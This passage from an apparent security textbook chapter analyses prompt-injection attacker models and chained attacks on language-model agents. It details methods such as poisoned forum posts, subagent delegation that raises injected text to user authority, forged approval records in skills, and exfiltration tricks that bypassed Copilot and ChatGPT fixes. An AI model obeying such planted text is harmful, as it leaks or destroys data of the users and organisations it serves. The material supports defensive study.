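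A later count covers GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Many projects there use agents to sort bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account can file. The agent reads each new report as it arrives, so an attacker doesn't need the report to rank well in search results. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive.

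Only 43 of the 2,281 confirmed hidden texts addressed to AI were attacks, or about one attack per 3.3 million items examined. Two thirds of the texts were messages from projects to their own agents. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal passwords or other secrets. Nine named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's published configuration first, which is more preparation than most web injections show.

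When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments before the model read the page reduced this to zero. The researchers also report that hidden AI-directed text more than doubled between June and September 2026, from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new items. But projects' messages to their own agents grew fivefold over the same period, so this increase is weak evidence that attacks increased.

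Their study also shows that an automated count can be badly wrong. A language model had labelled 1,019 of the items they reviewed as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of those and found 11 other attacks that the model had labelled as something milder.

Nakibly and Babo describe GitHub's rate of 16 per million items as comparable to 13 per million pages on the open web. The web figure includes injections from two extra databases that Khodayari's team searched specifically for injections. The Common Crawl figure of about 10 per million is the fairer comparison, though the two studies also used different detection methods.

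Criminals may soon need less skill to plant such text. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw injection tools advertised on closed criminal forums from about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) covers the same research and includes malicious web pages among the attack types. The adverts are some evidence of demand, but they don't show that the tools work. For an attacker model, the price matters mainly because it lowers the budget b that an unskilled attacker needs.

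### A site owner who only watches

A site owner can also learn about an assistant's user without planting a false fact or a harmful instruction. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built SNOOP, which infers what the user asked from the links the user's agent chooses.

In their example, someone asks a research agent why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 among children. The agent reads a medical page, follows a link to further references, and arrives at the attacker's site. The site offers one link about clinical outcomes and another about biological mechanisms, and the agent chooses the second. The next page offers links about immune response and pathogenesis, and the agent chooses immune response. The attacker now knows roughly what the user is researching, although the agent never sent the question to anyone.

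This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something that nobody designed to carry it. A choice among k links reveals at most log₂ k bits, so four links reveal at most 2 bits, and six rounds of four links can distinguish at most 4⁶ = 4,096 possibilities. Longer menus make the agent's choice harder to interpret. In a single round, SNOOP's designers identified the agent's interest 93.8% of the time with four links, but only 50% with sixteen. SNOOP therefore starts with broad subjects and narrows them down, and it saves its progress in case the agent returns.

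Liang and colleagues tested four agents, each with three models, on 500 questions from StackExchange and 378 turns of conversation involving 26 personas. They scored SNOOP with F1, which combines the share of its guesses that were right with the share of the true concepts it recovered, where 1 is perfect. SNOOP averaged 0.89 on the StackExchange questions and 0.79 on the conversations, using about six rounds per question. It averaged 0.80 on profiles of the personas, which covered details such as location and interests.

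The scores for questions exclude trials where the site obtained no usable series of choices, which were 6% of the StackExchange trials and 17% of the conversation trials. When the researchers replaced one agent's choices with random ones as a control, the score for StackExchange questions fell from 0.81 to 0.10, so SNOOP inferred the questions from the choices and not by guessing what people usually ask.

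The study assumed that the attacker could add a link to a page the agent was already going to read. The researchers ran the tasks beforehand to find pages that agents visit early, then added the link to about 2,600 of them. An ordinary site owner would first have to attract the agent or get a link onto someone else's popular page. The scores therefore measure what a site owner can learn from an agent that visits, and p₁ is still unknown.

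Once the agent has arrived, though, permissions don't stop the attack, because a browsing agent must be able to follow links. Filters that look for hostile instructions or outgoing secrets have very little to detect. Four existing defences lowered SNOOP's scores by at most 0.03. In the same environment, planted instructions to send a secret outright succeeded in only 0.38% of trials. The researchers' own countermeasure fetches all the linked pages and lets the agent choose among local copies. This reduced the score for StackExchange questions to 0.39, but the agent had to fetch over four times as many pages.

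In the attacker model, a site owner's O should therefore include the server's request log, even if the owner never sees an answer. What the owner can do with the log also depends on whether they can connect it to a person. Knowing that somebody's agent is reading about bankruptcy is of little use by itself, but it could be very useful to a lender who recognises the network address.

### Whether a persuasive merchant is an attacker

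Dunmoor sells pumps, so other people's shopping agents read its product pages. Its marketing staff might put the noise level in decibels at the top of those pages, because agents compare numbers. They might call the pump an excellent choice for small gardens, or hide a line telling agents to leave rival brands off their lists. In each case, Dunmoor has resource control over a customer's agent and profits if the agent chooses its pump.

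If we judged by wording, and called Dunmoor an attacker when its page contained instructions to the agent, we would catch the hidden line but miss a false noise level and SNOOP. We would also wrongly label some harmless authors as attackers, such as the site owners Google found who wrote instructions for AI summaries to include useful context.

Concealment, another candidate, is a good reason for suspicion, since an honest seller seldom needs to tell agents something that customers can't see. But websites have long carried invisible descriptions for search engines, and most of the hidden texts on GitHub were notes that projects had written for their own agents.

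Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to turn somebody else's agent against the people that agent serves, whoever wrote the text. Applied to visible text as well, this definition gives sensible answers in the clear cases. A false noise level or an order to ignore rivals harms the customer, while an accurate noise level helps the customer even though Dunmoor profits from it. The definition also covers a site built to extract a user's private question, even if its links are politely worded.

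Promotion such as calling a pump "an excellent choice for small gardens" is harder to classify. Nakibly and Babo count text that misleads an agent's user as an attack, but they put promotion in a separate category, text that steers what an agent writes to benefit whoever wrote the text. Someone still has to decide when promotion becomes misleading. A reasonable test is whether the customer would object if they saw what the agent had read and how it had changed the choice. Most people would object if their agent reliably bought whichever pump was described as excellent, but not if it gave the word as little weight as they do. A merchant who knew about that flaw and used the word to take advantage of it would be exploiting the customer's agent.

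The attacker model for a shopping agent should include every seller who gains from what the agent buys, because honest and dishonest sellers can write to the same pages and the agent can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with. The designer doesn't have to decide which sellers deserve blame. One useful test is to change only the adjectives on a product page and see whether the agent buys something different.

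## How an attacker turns one kind of access into another

The same person may be both a black-box user and a content poisoner, and can use what they gain in one role to get further in the other. In a chained attack, the access gained at one step makes the next step possible.

### Capabilities, steps and reach

Suppose an attacker holds a set C of capabilities. A capability is a place they can write to, something they can observe or a fact they know, so C combines W, O and K from the earlier notation. Each step s that the system allows requires a set of capabilities, pre(s), and adds another set, add(s). The attacker can take the step if pre(s) ⊆ C, and afterwards holds C ∪ add(s).

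To find everything the attacker can obtain from a starting set C₀, take every available step, add what it yields, and repeat:

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ {everything in add(s), for each step s with pre(s) ⊆ Cₖ}.

The process ends when a round adds nothing new. It has to end if the list of capabilities is finite, because every earlier round adds at least one. The final set is the attacker's reach, R(C₀). The order of the steps doesn't affect this set, since gaining a capability never makes another step unavailable.

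A system protects a goal from this attacker only if the goal lies outside R(C₀). An attacker model that lists only C₀ therefore understates what the attacker can do whenever an available step adds to C₀. For example, Dunmoor customers start without access to internal tickets, but one of them might still be able to gain it.

Two attackers together can also reach more than they could separately, because a step may need something from each of them. *Safety Graph* (2026), a paper on industrial control systems, describes a step with four preconditions. An attacker can discover a controller on a plant's network only if the attacker is present, has compromised the operator's control panel, and is diverting local network traffic, and the controller is running.

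In that paper's formal definition, a step can also remove conditions. At Dunmoor, a crude forum post might get the attacker banned from posting. The order of steps then matters, and an exact calculation may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations of n capabilities. A defender can avoid this by ignoring removals. As long as no step requires the attacker to lack something, ignoring removals can only overestimate the attacker's reach, so anything outside the calculated reach is safe from the real attacker too. Ignoring the resources each step requires can also only overestimate the reach.

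Leaving out a step is more dangerous. If Dunmoor's engineers forgot that staff sessions also search the web, they would wrongly calculate that an attacker could not reach the tickets.

Security engineers have long used software to look for such paths in ordinary computer networks. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) credits a system called MulVAL with pioneering the use of logical rules to build graphs of these paths automatically. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a 2025 framework called ATAG extends MulVAL with rules for how language-model agents interact. *AgentLens* (2026) builds a graph from an agent's implementation and searches it for paths from external inputs to security-critical operations. The paper argues that a list of isolated weaknesses isn't enough, because an agent turns a request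 into actions over several connected steps.

Dehghantanha reduces such a graph to one number, the Privilege-Escalation Distance, which is the length of the shortest path from any untrusted input to any privileged action. This makes it quick to notice when a new feature has created a shortcut. But by default every step has a length of one, so a step that works 3% of the time counts the same as one that always works. The shortest path can also hide the fact that a step requires two conditions at once.

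### The attack on Dunmoor's assistant

The attacker has a customer account at Dunmoor and an account on a public repair forum. They ask the chat box about several common faults and read the list of sources under each answer. One forum thread appears whenever they ask about a jammed impeller. They have an old post in that thread and edit it to include text addressed to the assistant.

A few days later, a member of staff asks the assistant the same question on behalf of a caller. The search returns the thread, and the edited post enters the context of a staff session. If the model follows the instructions in the post, it sends a request for some internal tickets and then a request to email them to the attacker. The software outside the model checks who is logged in and allows both requests because the user is a member of staff.

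*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) models attacks on a healthcare system and links each defence to the precondition or action it blocks, an approach that also works here.

| Step | Held before | Held afterwards as well | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions as a customer | A customer account and a forum account | Knowledge of which thread the assistant reads | Hiding the list of sources, which would also make answers harder for honest customers to check |
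| Edit a post in that thread | Knowledge of the thread and permission to edit the post | Text on a page the assistant reads | Moderation by the forum, or a search limited to pages Dunmoor has approved |
| Wait for staff to ask about the fault | Text on the page | Text in the context of a staff session | No web search in staff sessions |
| The model follows the text | Text in that context | Influence over tool calls made with staff permissions | A model that ignores the text, or software that withdraws access to tickets and mail once the assistant has read a public page |
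| The assistant sends the email | Influence over those tool calls | The contents of internal tickets | A rule that the assistant may send a ticket only to the customer who filed it |

The assistant has become a confused deputy, using a staff member's authority for the attacker. The attacker doesn't steal a password or break into Dunmoor's software, and the login check works correctly.

The attack would still work if the last rule in the table let the assistant send mail to any registered customer, because the attacker is one.

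The attacker may use the tickets to continue the attack. For example, the tickets might show how staff write to one another, which would help the attacker make the next message more convincing. In the formal account, the tickets become part of C, and the engineers have to check again which steps are available to the attacker.

The attacker could have put the text in a support ticket instead of on the forum. Removing web search from staff sessions would therefore block only the forum route. Restricting outgoing mail would block both routes, because both end with the same email.

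*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to three routes an attacker might use to plant a hidden compromise in agents. The routes share six conditions, so preventing any one of them blocks all three routes. A defender who can't prevent a shared condition would have to prevent at least two others to block all three. Dunmoor's engineers should therefore start by looking for conditions that several routes share, though their list may be missing a route.

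### The odds of the whole chain

Reach describes what is possible, but not how likely it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edited page has a 50% chance of ranking high enough for the assistant to use it, and that if it does, staff sessions will retrieve it 100 times. Each retrieval has a 3% chance of ending with the tickets in the attacker's mailbox. The chance of at least one success is then

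0.5 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.5 × 0.952 ≈ 0.48, or about 48%.

An engineer might instead multiply the two probabilities first, giving each of 100 staff questions a 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.5% chance of leading to a success. If those chances were independent, the result would be

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or about 78%.

The second calculation is wrong because it redraws the page's ranking for each of the 100 questions, when the ranking is determined only once. If the page doesn't rank, no staff session retrieves it, so the true probability can't exceed 50% however many questions staff ask. With 1,000 questions, the second calculation would give almost 100%.

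The first calculation also assumes that the 3% means the same text works on some retrievals and fails on others by chance. If instead 3% of possible texts work every time and the rest never work, an attacker who has planted one text succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.5%.

All three calculations give the same expected number of successes, 1.5 per 100 questions. They differ in how those successes are distributed, and for stolen tickets the first success matters most. To estimate the risk from a chain, testers therefore need to know which failures would recur on the next attempt, as well as the average success rate. They can find out by repeating one planted text many times and then trying different texts. In practice the answer probably lies between the extremes in these calculations, since search rankings change and staff word their questions differently.

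A customer account also makes the attack more likely to succeed. A forum member without one can still reach the tickets by guessing the right thread, but a customer can check whether the assistant cites the edited page and try another thread if it doesn't. With three threads, each with an independent 50% chance of ranking, the chance that at least one ranks is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and the chance of stealing the tickets rises to about 83%.

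### The promptware kill chain

In security engineering, a "kill chain" is a list of the stages of an intrusion. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a seven-stage chain for language-model systems. It defines promptware as a text, image or audio input that manipulates a model into carrying out malicious activity with the application's permissions.

| Stage | What happens | When an attack needs it |
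|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | Always |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past a restriction | Only if the model would otherwise refuse |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text gets the model to look for files, tools and other agents it can use | Optional, because an attacker who knows the application can plan the later steps in advance |
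| Persistence | The text survives beyond a single call to the model | Only for command and control |
| Command and control | The system keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | Optional; it requires persistence and a system that fetches untrusted data from the internet |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | Only if the target lies beyond the first system, or the attacker wants more victims |
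| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result they wanted, such as stolen data | Always, if the attack is to achieve anything |

Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. Text in a stored document or email takes effect again only when a search returns it, while text in the assistant's long-term memory can enter every later session, whatever the user asks about. Dunmoor's forum post depends on retrieval, so its ranking matters a lot in the calculation.

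Older kill chains begin with reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the target before breaking in. Brodt and colleagues put it after initial access, and the injected text carries it out. This order makes sense for text on a public web page, which may end up in an application its author has never seen. But it leaves out the opening of the Dunmoor attack, when the customer asks about impellers before any hostile text exists. Those questions don't belong to any of the seven stages. An investigator who follows the list would start with the edited post and might never look at the chat logs, which could show who had been asking about that thread.

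Brodt and colleagues also use "privilege" in an unusual way in their list, to mean the model's willingness to do things it was trained or told not to do. At Dunmoor, the important change is from a customer's permissions to a staff member's, and it happens when the post enters a staff session. They count this as part of initial access. If the model then sends the email without a jailbreak, the attack involves no privilege escalation in their sense, even though the attacker can now use staff permissions.

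The comparison with malware could make loosely related events look like a plan. A computer worm contains the code that carries it from one stage to the next, whereas the Dunmoor attack depends on a search engine's ranking and a staff member's question, neither of which the attacker controls. Brodt and colleagues concede that attackers may skip, merge or overlap stages, and call the chain "not a rigid taxonomy". None of the 36 cases they classify covers more than five stages.

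The objection is right about the order, since the only firm dependencies are that the attacker must get in first and that command and control needs persistence. The number of stages is also a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is, since an attack that enters a staff session and immediately emails every ticket has very few.

Despite this objection, the events are still related. On that route, for example, the rest of the attack can't happen without the forum post, whereas it's less likely but still possible without the customer's questions. Preconditions and probabilities can express this difference, but a numbered list of stages can't. The kill chain is more useful as a checklist for defenders who have thought only about keeping hostile text out, because it prompts them to consider what that text could do after it gets in.

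### How text gains authority inside a system

The Dunmoor attacker gains authority because a staff member happens to open the session. Text can also gain authority inside a system, when one part passes it to another.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models as agents that could run commands on a computer, and tried to get each one to install malware by three routes. In the direct route, a malicious user asked the agent to install it. In the retrieved route, an innocent user asked an ordinary question and the agent found the request hidden in a document. In the agent-to-agent route, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which had command-line access, to carry out the request.

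The direct route worked on 17 of the 18 models, the retrieved route on 15, and the agent-to-agent route on all 18. Llama 4 refused by both the direct and retrieved routes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused only by the retrieved route, but all three complied when the request came from another agent.

These counts are high partly because of how the researchers defined success. They tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. They also used minimal system prompts and arranged the poisoned document so that the agent was likely to retrieve it. Because so many models failed by every route, it was hard to measure how much the agent-to-agent route added.

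Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. That is one explanation, but the second agent also received the command without the manipulative text that accompanied it in the document. That text may be why some models refused the command when they read it there.

A follow-up test on three models shows that handing a request to another agent can also stop an attack. When the only tool was meant to check whether another computer responds, the direct and retrieved routes still worked because the agents passed on a command hidden in the address. The agent-to-agent route failed on all three models because the second agent extracted the address and dropped the rest. It worked again with a file-search tool that could also run commands. The handoff therefore helps the attacker only if the harmful part of the request survives and the second agent has a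 tool that can carry it out.

*When Context Gets Root*, published a year later, explains more specifically why handoffs are dangerous. It studies coding agents, in which software called a harness runs the tools and assembles the context for each model call. Text from a stranger's file enters at the tool level, which ranks below user messages and the top, "system-effective" level. Privilege escalation occurs if the harness later presents the same text at a higher level.

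An attacker who can only plant text in a file may gain a user's authority when the main agent delegates a task to a subagent, a separate session that does part of the work. The harness gives the subagent its task as a user message, even if the main agent took the task from a stranger's file. The subagent may follow the order of precedence correctly but have the wrong information about who is asking.

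The researchers tested this on six harnesses with 13 attack objectives, including stealing secrets, deleting a database and giving an outsider remote control. In each case, a user asked the agent to set up a small to-do application from files that the attacker controlled, with the harmful code in plain view. For comparison, the researchers first tried three known methods that leave the attacker's text at the tool level, with up to ten attempts each.

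| Harness | Objectives reached with text at the tool level (of 13) | Objectives reached through delegation (of 13) | Success per attempt through delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 | 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | 0 | 13 | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 7 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | 1 | 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | 0 | 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | 1 | 13 | 72.5% |

The success rates per attempt are a better guide to risk than the perfect scores, because the researchers allowed up to ten attempts at each objective. Most failures came before the text reached the user level. Once it had, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time, averaged over all configurations tested.

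Three of the harnesses can use a second model to review each action before it runs. This review blocked every attack that stayed at the tool level, but attacks that used delegation still reached all 13 objectives on all three harnesses. In one case, Codex's reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk, then approved it because the user seemed to have asked for it. The reviewer had the same false information as the subagent, so its review was not an independent check.

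An attacker can give text still more authority by using one escalation to prepare another. The researchers used delegation to install a custom subagent whose standing instructions the harness would later load at the system-effective level. When the instructions stated the harmful behaviour openly, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of objective and configuration, and Claude Code refused every time. When they only pointed to a separate file containing the harmful code, the attack succeeded in all 117, with an average success rate of 80.3% per attempt.

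That average covers only the second stage. On Claude Code with the reviewer switched on, installing the subagent succeeded 46.2% of the time and the later attack 76.5%. If the stages are independent, the whole chain would succeed about 35% of the time.

*When Context Gets Root* describes an attack that begins with an indirect prompt injection under the usual definition, because text in the repository has to get the main agent to delegate a task that its user never requested. The paper states that its attacker doesn't rely on prompt injection, which is true only in the narrow sense that the text asks for something that looks harmless and the harness carries out the rest of the attack. The attacker also knows how the harness works, and the researchers used a different approach for Claude Code because it was less likely to accept open requests to delegate. The results therefore apply to an attacker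 who prepares for a particular harness, not one who plants the same text everywhere.

Text can also gain authority without delegation. The researchers got agents to save a stranger's request as a long-term goal or a scheduled task, which the harness later returned as a user message. They tested four such arrangements across three harnesses, and the attack achieved every objective in all four. With a scheduled task, the harmful action can happen hours or days after the agent reads the file that caused it, which makes the attack harder to trace.

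An attacker can achieve something similar without changing the level of the text. *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026; a different team from MINJA's) studies skills, which are reusable packages of instructions that people download for their agents. In its example, a user asks for a summary of some files and says to keep the originals. One malicious skill gets the agent to record, truthfully, that the summary is finished and, falsely, that a source file is approved for deletion. A later skill directs the agent to act on the record, and the agent deletes the file.

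Across six models and four kinds of harmful action, such chains succeeded in 512 of 690 attempts, or 74.2%. The researchers compared several versions of the attack on GPT-5.4:

| Version of the attack | Success on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Full chain of skills | 84.3% |
| Same chain, but the record says the action is not authorised | 27.0% |
| All the instructions merged into one skill | 17.4% |
| One skill that states the harmful goal directly | 3.5% |

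The gap between the first two rows suggests that the false approval matters a great deal. But the researchers replaced the approval with an explicit refusal rather than omitting it, and the attack still succeeded more than a quarter of the time. Merging the skills both put all the instructions together and removed the written record. The comparisons therefore don't show how much each feature contributes.

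Longer chains weren't reliably stronger. A four-skill attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 90.3% of the time, but adding a fifth skill that did nothing useful reduced that to 45.2%. The attacker in these tests knew the user's task and starting files. The malicious skills were already available to the agent, so the success rates don't account for how likely someone is to download them.

Users might not notice the attacks. On GPT-5.4, the agents' scores on the original tasks changed by only 2.6 percentage points on average across the four kinds of attack. These scores include runs in which the attack failed, so they don't prove that every successful attack left the user's task intact.

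Dong, Ma and colleagues also prove that an agent can't settle whether it has permission by studying a record that would look the same either way. Let f(v) be the probability that the agent allows an action after seeing v, the record and whatever else is in view at that point. Let P₊ be the distribution of v when the user has permitted the action, and P₋ the distribution when the user has forbidden it. The rate of wrongly allowed actions, FA, is the average of f under P₋. The rate of wrongly denied actions, FD, is 1 minus the average of f under P₊. Adding them gives

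FA + FD = 1 − (average of f under P₊ − average of f under P₋) ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference that any such rule f could produce between the two averages. If the record looks the same in both cases, TV is 0 and the two error rates add up to 1. An agent that allows 30% of such actions will wrongly allow 30% of the forbidden ones and wrongly deny 70% of the permitted ones. Reading the record more carefully doesn't help, and neither does checking that nobody has altered it. The agent has to consult something else, such as the user's original request.

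When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to treat files written during a skill as untrusted and to check them against the original request, the attack's success rate fell from 84.3% to 59.1%. The share of checks passed on harmless tasks also fell, from 86.7% to 56.3%. The proof shows that the original request contains information the record may lack, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will use that information well.

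Dunmoor's case summaries have the same weakness. If a customer persuades the assistant to write that a manager has agreed to a refund, the note may look exactly like a genuine one. Rereading the summary in a later staff session won't show whether the manager agreed. That would require checking the accounts system, assuming that only managers can record approvals there.

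## Chained attacks that have been demonstrated or carried out

The attack on Dunmoor's assistant is invented. Evidence that similar chains work comes from laboratory experiments, from researchers who attack real products and report the flaws to their makers, and from malicious intrusions.

A laboratory experiment can show that a chain is possible and how often it works under the researchers' conditions. But the researchers choose the permissions, the filters and often what the system retrieves, so the result may not apply to any system in use. A demonstration on a real product avoids this problem because the vendor made those choices. However, it usually shows only that the chain worked at least once, and can't show that anyone used the flaw before the vendor fixed it. A real intrusion shows that somebody thought the attack worth trying, but the public rarely learns how many other attempts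 failed.

Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a security company's catalogue of attacks on businesses' language-model systems, describes a test by Tenet Security that falls between a product demonstration and a real intrusion. Many companies collect error reports from their software through a service called Sentry, and an outsider who knows a company's public Sentry identifier can submit a false report. When a developer asks a coding agent to look into recent errors, the agent reads the false report and may run the attacker's software with the developer's permissions. Tenet found 2,388 organisations open to this attack and saw more than 100 agents act on its false reports. These agents belonged to real organisations and had the permissions their owners had given them. The figures don't give a success rate because they don't include the number of agents that read a false report and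 ignored it.

### The review of 36 cases

Brodt and colleagues applied their seven-stage kill chain to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and counted the stages each one covered. In their abstract, they report that at least 21 covered four or more stages, but in their introduction they give the figure as at least 15. A recount of the rows in their main table gives 22. Fifteen is the correct number for 2025 and January 2026 alone.

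| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.67 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3.95 |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more stages over time. But most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and only three cases are from 2023. The average has hardly changed since 2024, and the maximum has been five since March of that year.

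The counts also depend on what qualifies as a stage. Brodt and colleagues credit an attack with persistence when its text sits in a mailbox or document store until a search returns it, but not when a hostile web page waits in the same way. Nine cases have persistence only in this weak sense. If it didn't count, five of them would drop from four stages to three, leaving 17 cases with four or more.

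Only one case, a demonstration from August 2024, includes reconnaissance. This is a poor measure of how much attackers prepare, because the scheme counts reconnaissance only when the injected text carries it out inside the system.

In roughly ten cases, the attacker sent the text to the target in an email, message, invitation, form or ticket. Eight attacks began with a web page, six with code or a bug report in a software project, and only four with the attacker typing to the model directly. The other eight used links, files, images, a malicious tool server, or a mixture of routes. In most cases, the attacker resembles the content poisoner more than the black-box user. The table contains no case in which the attacker questions a system as a user and then plants text in something that system reads.

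Brodt and colleagues call their cases prominent but don't say how they chose them. Researchers are more likely to publish an attack that works than one that fails, and long chains attract more attention than short ones. The sample also depends heavily on a few people. Johann Rehberger is the cited source for 12 of the 36 cases. Ben Nassi, a co-author of the review, co-wrote three of the nine five-stage cases, including the one with reconnaissance. The cases may all be sound, but they can't show what share of attacks on language-model systems have many stages, or whether that share is growing.

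### Morris II, a worm in the laboratory

The oldest of the five-stage cases is Morris II, a worm that Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated against email assistants in March 2024. The attacker starts with only the ability to email someone whose assistant drafts replies using stored messages.

The assistant stores the attacker's email with the rest of the mailbox. Later, when it searches the mailbox to draft a reply to someone else, it may retrieve that email. Its text gets the model to misuse the mailbox, for example by leaking personal data or sending spam, and to copy that text into the reply. The next recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the process can repeat. The attacker gains access to mailboxes they have never written to, and their text arrives from someone the recipient knows.

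Whether such a worm keeps spreading depends on how many vulnerable assistants it reaches and how often it succeeds. Let m be the number of people a compromised assistant writes to before someone stops it, a the share of them with a similarly vulnerable assistant, and q the chance that a message compromises such an assistant. The average number of new victims per compromised assistant is then

R = m × a × q.

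The outbreak grows if R is greater than 1. If q is 0.2, a number invented for illustration, m × a has to be greater than 5. Six messages are then enough if every recipient has a vulnerable assistant, but it takes more than 100 if only one in 20 does. These counts are minimums, since the calculation assumes that every recipient is a new target. An experiment can estimate q for one setup, while a depends on what software people use.

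Nobody outside the experiment was harmed, and no particular product had a flaw for a vendor to fix. The researchers proposed a filter that checks whether an assistant's output copies what it has read. It can slow the worm's spread, but only after the first assistant has been compromised.

Researchers have since built worms that depend less on one kind of email assistant. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a self-replicating attack in a production-scale ecosystem whose agents treated hostile text as legitimate updates from other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spreads between different agent frameworks through files the frameworks save, without any human action. These research demonstrations make it less plausible that a worm would need a specially arranged mailbox, but they aren't evidence of one spreading among the public.

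### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct an attack on it that the company Aim Security developed in January 2025. The attacker could only send an email to an employee. They had no account and couldn't query Copilot.

The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search returned the email along with internal documents. The email's text then caused Copilot to add a remote image to its answer, with confidential details in the image's address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

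Two more safeguards should have prevented this. One removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an alternative format. The other allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those sites was a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. If the attacker had got past only the first, the employee would still have had to click a link, but getting past both made the theft automatic.

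Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email. The employee still has to ask a question that leads the search to return it. Like the forum post at Dunmoor, the email works only if it is retrieved, but it competes only with the contents of one company's mailboxes and files.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers didn't have to install anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. It reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores estimate how bad an attack could be, not whether one took place.

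Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in commercial use. Only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, though "weaponized" suggests a criminal did. It may also not have been the first demonstration of its kind, since Brodt and colleagues list earlier ones against Bing Chat in June 2023 and Slack's AI assistant in August 2024.

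### ZombieAgent, which got round an earlier fix

A vendor can also fix a chain in a way that leaves a similar one open. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A crafted email got the agent to collect private information from a user's Gmail inbox, add it to a web address the attacker controlled, and visit that address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. From then on, ChatGPT could open web addresses only exactly as it had received them, so it could no longer add data to them.

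Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how Radware's Zvika Babo got round OpenAI's fix, which had restricted what ChatGPT could write in a web address. His attack, ZombieAgent, again started with an email to someone who had connected a mailbox to ChatGPT. The email supplied a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character. ChatGPT could then leak the stolen text without altering any of the addresses, by opening them in the order that spelled out the text. With 37 addresses, enough for the letters, digits and a space, each choice can reveal up to log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 bits. SNOOP used the same principle to infer a user's question from an agent's choice of links.

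The user had to ask ChatGPT to do something with their email. The attacker could then obtain data from the mailbox or other connected services. Radware also claims that it made the compromise persist, so that the attacker would receive every later conversation, and that it spread the compromise to further victims. Babo reported the attack in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no victims.

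A victim of ShadowLeak might not have known that data had been stolen, because it left from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the transfer could therefore be missing from records kept by the user's browser and employer. An employer who searched those records and found nothing would have had little evidence that no data had been stolen.

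### AgentForger in OpenAI's Workspace Agents

EchoLeak and ZombieAgent misused assistants that their victims had already set up, while AgentForger created a new one. The security company Zenity Labs found AgentForger in a ChatGPT feature that lets employees build agents for their work, as described in The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

The attacker had to get an employee to click a link to ChatGPT's own website. The employee had to be logged in, with at least one service, such as Outlook or Slack, already connected. The link contained instructions for the agent builder, which ran them without asking the employee to confirm. The builder created an agent with access to the connected services, switched off the approval requests for reading, writing and deleting, and scheduled the agent to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the employee's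 inbox for orders from the attacker and emailed back the results.

An attacker who at first could only send a link therefore gained most of the employee's access for as long as the agent remained. In Zenity's tests, the agent mapped the organisation, found pay data and a database password, and sent colleagues phishing messages from the employee's account. This would probably count as at least six stages in the kill chain of Brodt and colleagues, more than any case in their review, which ends in January 2026.

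AgentForger exploited a weakness in how ChatGPT identified the author of its instructions. The builder treated the attacker's text as the employee's request because it arrived in the employee's session. Giving some messages precedence over others would not have helped, because the text already had the rank of a user's message. The text could also change the approval settings, so the attacker could decide whether the instructions needed anyone's approval.

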